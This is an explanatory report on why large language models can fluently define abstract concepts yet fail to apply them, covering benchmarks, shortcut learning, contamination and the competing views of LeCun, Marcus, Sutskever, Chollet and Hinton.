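# Brittleness of large language models on high-level concepts: the gap between fluent answers and robust understanding

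## Fluent answers, abstract concepts and how language models are tested

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain almost any abstract concept in clear prose, but on some tests they fail to apply the concept they have just explained. For example, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line. The first line ended in "out", so the missing word had to rhyme with that, as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

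The choice of "soft" was not random, since the word suits a line about a sitting cat and half rhymes with "frost" and "lost". But those words end the second and fourth lines, which are the wrong lines to rhyme with. A person who could give GPT-4o's definition would be unlikely to write "soft" there, and even less likely to write it and then agree that it doesn't rhyme. One hand-picked example is weak evidence, but the same study reports similar failures in seven models across 32 concepts.

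In this report, a concept is a rule or set of rules that sorts cases into instances and non-instances. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haiku from other poems. Other concepts include "inside" and "sunk cost fallacy", the mistake of continuing a losing project because of what it has already cost. Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact rather than a concept, because it doesn't sort cases. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same distinction.

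Someone who understands the ABAB rhyme scheme can define it, tell whether a verse follows it, write a new verse that does, and repair one that doesn't. They can also apply it in an unfamiliar setting, such as a verse in invented words. People usually have these abilities together, so a teacher who hears a good definition seldom checks all the others. GPT-4o gave the definition and judged the pair of words correctly, but it failed at the repair. Robust understanding means having all these abilities and using them consistently across wordings and settings. Surface fluency is only producing well-formed, plausible text about the concept, which can include a correct definition.

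### How developers make a language model

Developers build a model in stages, and part of the dispute over its failures is about which stage to blame.

Large language models are first trained to predict the next word. The model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text with the last word missing, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Here "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate training program compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this many times on web pages, books, transcripts and any other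 text the developer can get. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights.

The quantity that this training pushes down is the loss. For a text with words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, it is the sum over all positions t of

−log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, a word that got probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word that got 0.01 adds 4.6. Concepts appear nowhere in the formula. A definition of ABAB and a poem in ABAB are just two stretches of text to predict, and no term in the loss rewards the network for making them agree. It may be that good prediction requires the concept anyway. That is a large part of what people disagree about.

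After this stage, a network continues text, so developers train it further on conversations, instructions and human feedback to make it answer questions. Workers compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best, and further training makes similar responses more likely. This process teaches a chatbot to be friendly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Because workers can only reward what looks good to them, they may reward a confident, well-phrased mistake.

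Since 2024, developers have produced reasoning models by adding a training stage that teaches language models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This stage mostly uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, and the training rewards successful attempts, making them more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that scientists still disagree about how to interpret these chains, even as the models that write them keep getting better results. GPT-4o, which put "soft" in the poem, is not a reasoning model.

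Critics often blame "the training paradigm" for brittle concepts without saying which stage of training they mean. Usually they mean next-word prediction on text, and the phrase is clearest when it refers only to that. Otherwise, people end up arguing about different stages. Even if next-word prediction cannot produce robust concepts, reinforcement learning might add them. And if a reasoning model succeeds where GPT-4o failed, its success does not show that next-word prediction alone is enough. Mitchell makes a related point in The Yale Review, where she writes that ChatGPT and its rivals have had so much extra training that they are no longer simply language models.

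### Benchmarks, shortcuts and contamination

Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method. One of the most widely used has been Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, according to Ananya's 2024 Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

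A model can achieve high accuracy by using a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the examples seen but is not the intended concept. In the standard example, which Mitchell recounts in *The Yale Review*, a 2018 paper described a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO* that doctors include a ruler to show how big a lesion is, and mostly do so when the lesion already looks suspicious.

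In a hypothetical dataset where rulers appeared in 90% of the malignant photographs and 10% of the benign ones, a network that classified photographs only by whether they contained a ruler would be right 90% of the time. Testing it on new photographs from the same clinics would not reveal the flaw, because the doctors there would still be measuring the lesions that worried them.

Changing the ruler in an image while leaving the lesion unchanged exposes a detector's reliance on the ruler. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial melanoma detector trained on more than 150,000 images in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added scale bars of six different designs to images of 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as harmless. With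 four of the six designs, that figure fell to between 43.9% and zero, so with the worst bar the network called every harmless mole a melanoma. It still detected the real melanomas about as well as before.

This is a clear example of brittleness, in which performance drops sharply after a change that should not matter to someone who has the concept. For example, a dermatologist does not change a diagnosis because of the brand of ruler used to measure a lesion.

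An ordinary test score can miss the problem. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used a public collection of skin images in which about half of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured patch. They trained one network on all the training images and another only on those without patches. Both networks reached an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Yet heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision showed that the network trained on all the images was using the patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Even on test images without patches, the two AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88, so the scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

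Removing one known shortcut also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the concept. *CAMEO* lists two other shortcuts in the same kind of data: the tone of the surrounding skin, and the dark ring that a particular clinic's camera leaves at the edge of the picture. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), researchers hid the inside of each lesion, then its outline, then its size. A network still learned to classify the images much better than chance, probably from traces of how the pictures were taken and collected.

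A language model can sometimes answer correctly by relying on which words usually appear together. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Common sense is enough to tell that "it" is the roof, but a model could also choose correctly because "roof" appears with "repaired" more often than "tree" does. Ananya describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for this in 2021 with RoBERTa, an earlier language model that had scored above 80% on the challenge in some cases. They altered the sentences until they made no sense and a person could not be expected to answer. RoBERTa still scored at least 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it was using something other than common sense to answer some of the questions.

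Contamination is a different fault, in which test items or close copies of them appear in the training data. This happens easily because benchmarks are mostly public and developers collect training text from across the web. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in GPT-4's training data. A contaminated test measures memory to some unknown degree. Comparing results on old and new questions can reveal contamination. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which Mitchell takes as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data. If the later problems were also harder, the drop would overstate the effect. New questions avoid contamination, but a model may still answer them using a shortcut unless the question writers also break the pattern that the shortcut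 relies on.

### Performance and competence

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they actually say. The distinction is also useful for language models, where performance is the observed score and competence is the underlying ability that the score is meant to measure. Ananya quotes Mitchell's warning that a model can outscore people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better than them at that ability.

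Shortcuts and contamination push performance above competence, but performance can also fall below competence. Four of the six scale bar designs ruined the melanoma detector's ability to clear harmless moles, but only two of the six significantly lowered its AUC. So with at least two of the harmful bars, the network may still have ranked melanomas above moles nearly as well as before, while the bar raised all the scores past the alarm threshold. This reading is tentative because the sample included only 23 melanomas. If it is right, a count of the detector's wrong answers would have hidden that it could still tell lesions apart fairly well.

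Psychologists who study babies and animals have long faced this problem, since they cannot ask their subjects what they understand. They use control experiments that hold the concept fixed and vary the cue subjects might be responding to instead, or vice versa. Mitchell complains in The Yale Review that AI researchers have not generally adopted methods this careful.

### Jagged intelligence

Brittleness concerns small changes to a single task. When comparing different tasks, researchers often use the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe excellent results on some tasks and surprising failures on similar ones. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the term to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. A posting on a linguists' mailing list, *Phrase*, reproduces Karpathy's message of July 2024, which gives the example of a leading model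 that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. In 2023, researchers running a field experiment with management consultants had already described a "jagged technological frontier". AI improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the pattern as "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. The holes would do less harm if users could predict them. People's failures are usually predictable because skill at one task predicts skill at related tasks. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can compare two decimals. A model may be very good on average and still be hard to rely on, because its average performance is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

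By late 2026, language models were proving major open conjectures. In one case, which Quanta Magazine dates to May of that year, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Brittleness remains an open question because such proofs don't show how reliably a model will apply a simple concept when the wording or setting changes.

There are three main views of the gap. The first is that it comes from the training method, because a system that learns by predicting the next word learns which words go together but never quite grasps the rule behind them. The second is that models do form real abstractions, because prediction at this scale requires them, and that the gap is closing as models improve. The third is that machine understanding differs in kind from human understanding, and that tests made for people sometimes overstate it and sometimes understate it.

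Experiments can address much of this disagreement. They can test whether models can use the concepts they define, whether their correct answers rest on the intended concept and survive rewording and irrelevant detail, and whether their skills carry over to unfamiliar versions of a task. They can also test whether models apply moral concepts consistently, though there is often no agreed answer to check against. It also matters what training on text builds inside the network. Many of the well-known failures come from models from 2023 to 2025, so each of these questions also requires checking whether newer models still fail in the same way.

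## The view that the training method is at fault

People who blame training for brittle concepts make at least four arguments. They say that text leaves out most of the world, that next-word prediction rewards any pattern that lowers the error, that neural networks generalise poorly from whatever they learn, and that a large store of skills is not intelligence. These arguments imply different failures, and evidence against one may not weaken the others, but critics often treat them as a single argument.

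### Text without the world

The best-known version of the argument about text comes from *AI and the limits of language*, a 2022 essay by the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. They start from the idea that every way of representing knowledge keeps some information and drops the rest. Language is good for describing discrete objects and their relations, but poor for describing irregular shapes, motion and the small adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. Readers use what they already know about the world to fill in what a sentence omits. For example, anyone who knows how big boxes and pens are can guess that "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen.

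Browning and LeCun accept that a model trained only on text learns something. A question has a few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that keeps predicting the right ones must pick up some real skills, such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem. They call the result shallow understanding and compare it to that of students who have picked up their professors' jargon. Explaining a concept, they write, is "different from the ability to use it practically". For example, a system can explain long division without being able to do it. They argue that more text would not help, because a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained.

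This description predates GPT-4o's trouble with the ABAB poem by three years and fits it quite well. The proposed cause, missing contact with the world, fits less well. GPT-4o had both the definition and the fact that the two words don't rhyme, but failed to combine them. A lack of experience with sound, which might be expected in a model trained mostly on text, doesn't explain that failure.

Melanie Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review is more specific about what kind of contact is missing. People have bodies, seek out information, intervene to see what happens, and care about the result. During next-word training, a network has no control over what text it gets. Mitchell grants that text on this scale captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds. She takes jaggedness as evidence that it isn't enough, arguing that the errors are so unlike human ones that any internal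 model of the world behind them must be unlike ours too. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the lack of a body is the cause, since a learner with a body and a poor learning method might make equally strange mistakes.

LeCun also argues from the amount of data children take in. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. Bytes are a poor measure of information, though, since one moment of a child's view looks much like the next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also thinks current training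 falls short, has noted that five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety. He is still fairly sure that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. If so, the child's advantage has more to do with how it learns than with how much it sees.

If language models are brittle because they learn from text without experiencing the world, they should fail more often on concepts that depend on perception and physical causation, such as "inside", than on formal ones, such as "prime number". Training on images and video should narrow this gap. Evidence against either prediction would count against the argument.

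On this test, the long-division example no longer holds up well, since long division is formal and language models now prove open conjectures. LeCun has since placed the models' limits elsewhere. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that word prediction performs very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable. As evidence, he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. This claim is more defensible than the one from 2022, but it is less useful for explaining brittle abstract concepts, because a rhyme scheme is a pattern in a sequence of words, the kind of material LeCun now says these models handle well.

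### Shortcuts that satisfy the loss

A second argument is that the training loss doesn't directly measure whether a network has learned a concept, so a shortcut that usually predicts the right word can achieve almost as low a loss as the concept would. This argument would apply even to a network that had read a complete description of the world.

A made-up example shows how weakly training can favour a concept over a shortcut. Suppose the training text has 10,000 places where a concept determines the next word, and a shortcut picks the same word in 9,900 of them. In those places, both the concept and the shortcut give the right word a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. In the other 100, the concept still gives it 0.9, but the shortcut gives it 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. The average loss is 0.105 with the concept and 0.150 with the shortcut. Learning the concept lowers the average loss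 by only 0.045, and the network may lower its loss more by learning something else. Yet a network using the shortcut would get nearly everything wrong on a test made up only of cases where the shortcut and the concept give different answers.

The example also shows the limit of the argument. Shortcuts can achieve most of the reduction in loss, but learning the concept would still reduce it slightly further. Enough training might therefore favour the concept, particularly if one rule replaces many separate shortcuts.

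The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models more or less stop there. In a 2022 exchange about GPT-3, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that updates had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted in his reply, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He attributed the gains mainly to more data about how people use words.

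Both men could cite the same improvement as support, because a model can pass an old example either by learning the concept or by training on more text that resembles the example. New cases can distinguish these explanations. If Marcus is right, a model should pass the examples that critics have made famous but fail close variants, and its accuracy should rise with how common a pattern is in the training text. High accuracy on new cases where the shortcut and the concept give different answers would be evidence against his view. So would finding the intended rule inside a network in a controlled training experiment, where researchers know exactly what text the network was trained on.

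Marcus has made similar complaints about reasoning models. In Communications of the ACM, he objects to grand promises about systems that cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Eight discs take 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, and one short rule generates them all: move the seven smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the seven back on top. Marcus accepts that people fail at such puzzles too, but says this is often because they run out of memory.

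However, the puzzle is a doubtful test of whether a system has the rule. A model that applied the rule with 99% accuracy on each move would get all 255 moves right in only about 8% of attempts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would succeed in about 77%. A failed attempt can therefore come from small slips as well as from a missing concept. The kind of error matters more than the failure itself, because occasional slips in an otherwise correct sequence would suggest that the model has the rule, while a plan that goes wrong from the start would suggest that it doesn't.

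### Poor generalisation

Sutskever helped to build the systems he criticises. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he set up to find a different approach. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel asked him why models seemed smarter on tests than their economic effect would suggest. Sutskever gave the example of someone asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the person points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between the two.

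Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is that developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, whereas for next-word training they used all the text they could get. They want good scores at launch, so they choose tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This would not matter much if models applied what they learnt to other work, but he says they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

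Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more variations.

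Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and that a machine could have one too. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning. The rest of his case is an anecdote and an analogy, and he gave no measurement of how much worse models generalise than people.

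This argument doesn't depend on text. It implies that adding images or more training tasks will improve models on what those additions cover and little else, so a model that wins programming contests may still work badly on an ordinary codebase. The best evidence against it would be narrow training that improved performance broadly, or a model that became as consistent as a person from a similar amount of practice. Patel raised the more practical possibility of widening the range of training tasks until it includes good judgement about real code. If developers can cover nearly everything users ask for, poor generalisation may matter less than Sutskever thinks. He expects current methods to keep improving models for a while and then "peter out".

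Sutskever's emphasis has shifted. Mitchell recounts that in 2023 he said a network trained to predict text was "learning a world model". He hasn't withdrawn that claim, and in the 2025 interview he described the training text as the whole world as people have projected it onto text. So he agrees with Browning and LeCun that today's training isn't enough, but disagrees with them about how much of the world text contains.

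### Skill without efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, approached the problem through a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages in his full formula, each task that the system masters contributes

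generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system has practised. Priors are what was built into the system at the start, and experience is what it has learnt from since. A developer can raise a system's skill at almost any fixed task by adding data, but the added experience increases the denominator and lowers the score. If Sutskever's two students had the same priors and did equally well on the same contest, and if hours were a fair measure of experience, the one who practised for 100 hours would have an efficiency score up to 100 times higher. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this kind of efficiency. In its puzzles, the solver must infer a new rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

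Experiments can test the claim that usually comes with this definition, that language models are skilled but not very intelligent, though they can't refute the definition itself. If the claim is right, models should do well on tasks that resemble their training and badly on new ones that people pick up from two or three examples. A model that learnt many unfamiliar tasks from as few examples, without special preparation, would be evidence against the claim.

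A model's score on Chollet's measure depends heavily on how one counts experience. The score would be close to zero, whatever the model did, if all the text it has read counted towards every task, but the same model could look like a very quick learner if only the examples supplied with a new task counted. Chollet's full formula counts only information relevant to the task, which seems fair, but nobody knows how to measure that for a network trained on much of the web.

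The definition also explains less about familiar concepts than people sometimes assume. A model could in principle learn the concept "haiku" inefficiently, from millions of examples, and still end up with a completely reliable grasp of it. Explaining why GPT-4o failed with a rhyme scheme that must have appeared many times in its training data therefore also requires an account of shortcuts or poor generalisation.

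### What newer training changes

Developers now train many models on images as well as text, connect them to software tools, and use a lot of reinforcement learning. These changes weaken the argument about text most, because the leading systems no longer learn from language alone. A model still has no body and no curiosity of its own, but when it writes code, runs it and reads the error message, it does some of the intervening that Mitchell says passive prediction lacks.

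LeCun replies that adding images in the usual way doesn't solve the problem. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that developers cut pictures into small squares and treat them like words. A model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary because the list is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and the earlier frames don't determine most of that frame's details. He also objects to fine-tuning on expert answers. However many questions developers cover, a long tail of others remains, and a system that looked brilliant can appear not to know a basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question. This failure is the kind of brittleness discussed here, and missing images don't cause it.

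LeCun also criticizes agents, the systems that take actions on a user's behalf. In April 2026 he said that almost none of them could predict the results of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Programming complicates his criticism, because an agent can often try a change, run the tests and undo it, so it needs less foresight than a robot carrying a tray of glasses.

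The argument about shortcuts holds up better when applied to reinforcement learning. In the basic method, as Sutskever describes it in the interview, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution, and training then uses the score of the final answer as the signal for every step. If the answer is right, a lucky or irrelevant step gets the same credit as a sound one. Over many varied problems, bad steps should lead to wrong answers more often and so be reinforced less, which makes the quality of the tasks very important.

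Critics also reply that the additions prove their point. LeCun says that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure language models. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argues that those two models did better when they could use symbolic tools, for example by running code. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had, and suggested that it was searching through possible chains of thought.

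This may well be right about where the gains came from. But it limits the criticism to next-word prediction alone, and nearly all the systems people now use have the additions.

### What the critics would build instead

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In his sense, a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with such a model could try out plans internally before acting. To avoid predicting every pixel, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns what the system sees now, x, and what comes next, y, into short lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from one list to the other. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

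‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

The encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the motion of each molecule in a gas, and keep what helps prediction. But if E drops everything and gives the same output for every input, P can match that output perfectly, and the error falls to zero although the system has learnt nothing. Preventing this collapse is the main technical difficulty. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

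Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In an interview with Marketplace (2025), he argued that people should program some of the rules of the world into the system. An explicit rule for ABAB would apply to every poem in the same way, whatever its words. But it is hard to get enough rules and to know which one a new situation calls for. Marcus acknowledges both problems in an April 2026 post, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The hybrid he praises there was built for one purpose, and he would like a general system that could work out what each occasion needs. In the same post he calls Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code "genuinely impressive", but says it makes plenty of mistakes and still can't be trusted. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum favours a related mixture. In *Language Is Not All You Need*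 (2026), he proposes combining language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of cognition, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence.

Chollet's alternative is program search. Given a few examples of a new task, the system looks for a short program that reproduces all of them, then runs it on the new case. This approach is attractive for abstract concepts because a program is a rule one can read, check and reuse. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so he would use a neural network to suggest which ones to try first. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

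Sutskever has said least about what he would build. He expects value functions to help. These estimate how well a task is going before it ends, so a model can learn from a mistake without waiting for the final score. But he thinks they mainly save time, and that a model could learn the same things without them. He also wants systems that keep learning after release, as a bright 15-year-old would in a first job. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence and likewise argues that systems should learn continually from their own experience.

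Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about the principle that would make machines generalise like people, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion, and Globes was still speculating about its first product in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

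## The view that models form real abstractions and the gap is closing

Sutskever, who later criticized current training, made the best-known case for it in March 2023. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that a network that learns to predict text well also learns about the world behind the text. People who take this view think models already have many of the concepts they misapply, so they expect better training to make these errors rare.

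### Why prediction might require concepts

The argument starts from the training loss. Averaged over a large body of text, a network's loss per word is

H + D.

H is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect predictor, and D measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. D is zero only if the network gives each possible next word its true probability in that context. Training that keeps lowering the loss therefore moves the network towards the true probabilities.

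The probabilities of the next token depend on whatever produced the text. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a physics professor who thinks in silence before answering a student. To predict a new answer accurately, a network has to work out how the professor would understand the question and apply physics to it. Storing old answers isn't enough, because most long passages are new. The network needs a representation that is much smaller than the text it learned from but still predicts new text well.

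Sutskever calls this compression. A word that the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, so a lower loss means a shorter record of the same text. A short record of a large collection of ABAB poems would probably use the ABAB rule. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes text as "a projection of the world" and says a network that compresses it well learns some representation of the process that produced it.

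His main example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word, which is the criminal's name, a reader has to have followed the clues. Sutskever claims that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text increases.

Sutskever also answered the objection that text leaves out the world. Networks trained only on text represent red as more like orange than like blue, although their training included no images. He thinks visual information leaks into text slowly, and that a network can make up for this by training on trillions of words, whereas a person hears perhaps a billion in a lifetime. On this account, images make learning faster, but few things are impossible to learn without them.

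Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, makes the argument more bluntly in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (2023). He says of next-word prediction, "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." He had been struck by ChatGPT's response to a joke he had emailed to someone at Fox News, "Fox News is an oxy moron." ChatGPT first said the sentence implied that Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space in "oxy moron", it gave a second meaning, a comparison between the channel and the addictive painkiller OxyContin.

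Hinton also thinks that people understand language in much the same way. He told R&D World that he introduced his small language model of 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Some philosophers go further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires. The case that models form abstract concepts doesn't depend on this stronger claim, since a system could apply the ABAB rule reliably without having desires.

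AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so a network trained on human writing could know more than the writers, contrary to a common objection. Doctors can record what happens to patients with a new disease without understanding the disease, but predicting the next line of each record would require understanding it.

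### From a perfect predictor to a real one

This argument is about what a network would need to predict perfectly or almost perfectly. Real networks fall short of that, and the argument doesn't show which concepts they learn first or whether they have learnt any particular one yet.

Sutskever's own example shows how little a hard inference may matter to the loss. Suppose a novel of 100,000 words has five equally likely suspects. A network that can't tell them apart gives the right name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61 on that word. A network that has solved the case might give it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Averaged over the novel, the difference is 0.000015 per word. Following the plot would also help predict other words, such as the culprit's evasions, but a network can still have a very good average loss without solving many mysteries.

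There is direct evidence that how well a model predicts text on average is a poor measure of its understanding. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, beat every player, though it is unlikely to have understood the passages better than they did. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that part of the models' lead may come from the general knowledge they store, and that good predictors may still be poor at planning.

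The statistician Andrew Gelman uses human behavior to dispute Hinton's claim that understanding is "the only way" to predict really well. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), he says that he spends much of his time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete himself, and that people can do this without understanding. Hinton could reply that this isn't *really good* prediction, but then his argument applies only to models that have reached that level, and someone has to show that a given model has reached it.

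*General agents contain world models* (2025) comes closer to supporting Sutskever's claim. It proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learnt a predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a method for extracting this model from the agent's choices, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent's performance improves. But the theorem applies only to goal-pursuing agents that already perform well on a wide range of goals, and a language model that fails unpredictably may not meet that condition.

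Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, also tested the detective example itself, asking three OpenAI models to name the culprits in mystery stories old enough to be out of copyright. GPT-4-turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1%. These scores don't show much, because the models had probably been trained on the stories and discussions of them. Changing all the characters' names lowered accuracy, though only by 1–3% according to a later review, and a model might still recognise a famous plot with the names changed. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) also describes the test as using the full texts of the novels, so the models may have been given the solutions.

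*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) describes a much better test, which uses 11 cases from a detective board game whose publisher doesn't distribute the texts online. Players read the clues one location at a time and answered questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models' performance rose from the lowest quarter of the human range to about the top 5%. The human group was only five students, so the exact rank means little, but the rise is large. The models did worse on the longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words.

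Sutskever's example described something models couldn't yet do well in 2023. On an earlier set of detective puzzles that Leelawat and Griffin review, GPT-4 solved 38%, while people solved between 40% and 60%. By late 2025, the best models could solve short, unseen cases. But about half of the improvement came with the switch to reasoning models, so it doesn't show that next-word prediction was enough. A model could also name the right culprit by relying on the conventions of mystery stories instead of the evidence. *WORTH Benchmark* points out that existing tests of this kind mostly score the conclusion without checking which sentences the model relied on.

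### Other explanations for failure

Those who argue that models have real concepts need to explain why models misuse them. They usually say that something kept the model from using a concept it had. The main explanations are too little reasoning time, an awkward input format, a poor prompt, slips in a long output, and a small or old model. Each can be tested because it implies that a specific change would restore performance.

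The most successful of these explanations so far is that models lack time. A standard network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, and writing out steps gives it more. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models were bad at reasoning in several steps only when they weren't allowed to think out loud. To test this in a particular case, researchers can ask a model one-step and many-step questions about the same concept, with and without room to reason. If time is the problem, the model should answer the one-step questions either way and the many-step questions when it has room to reason. If it lacks the concept, its answers would get longer but stay wrong. Researchers should use the same model throughout, because a reasoning model has had extra training as well as extra time.

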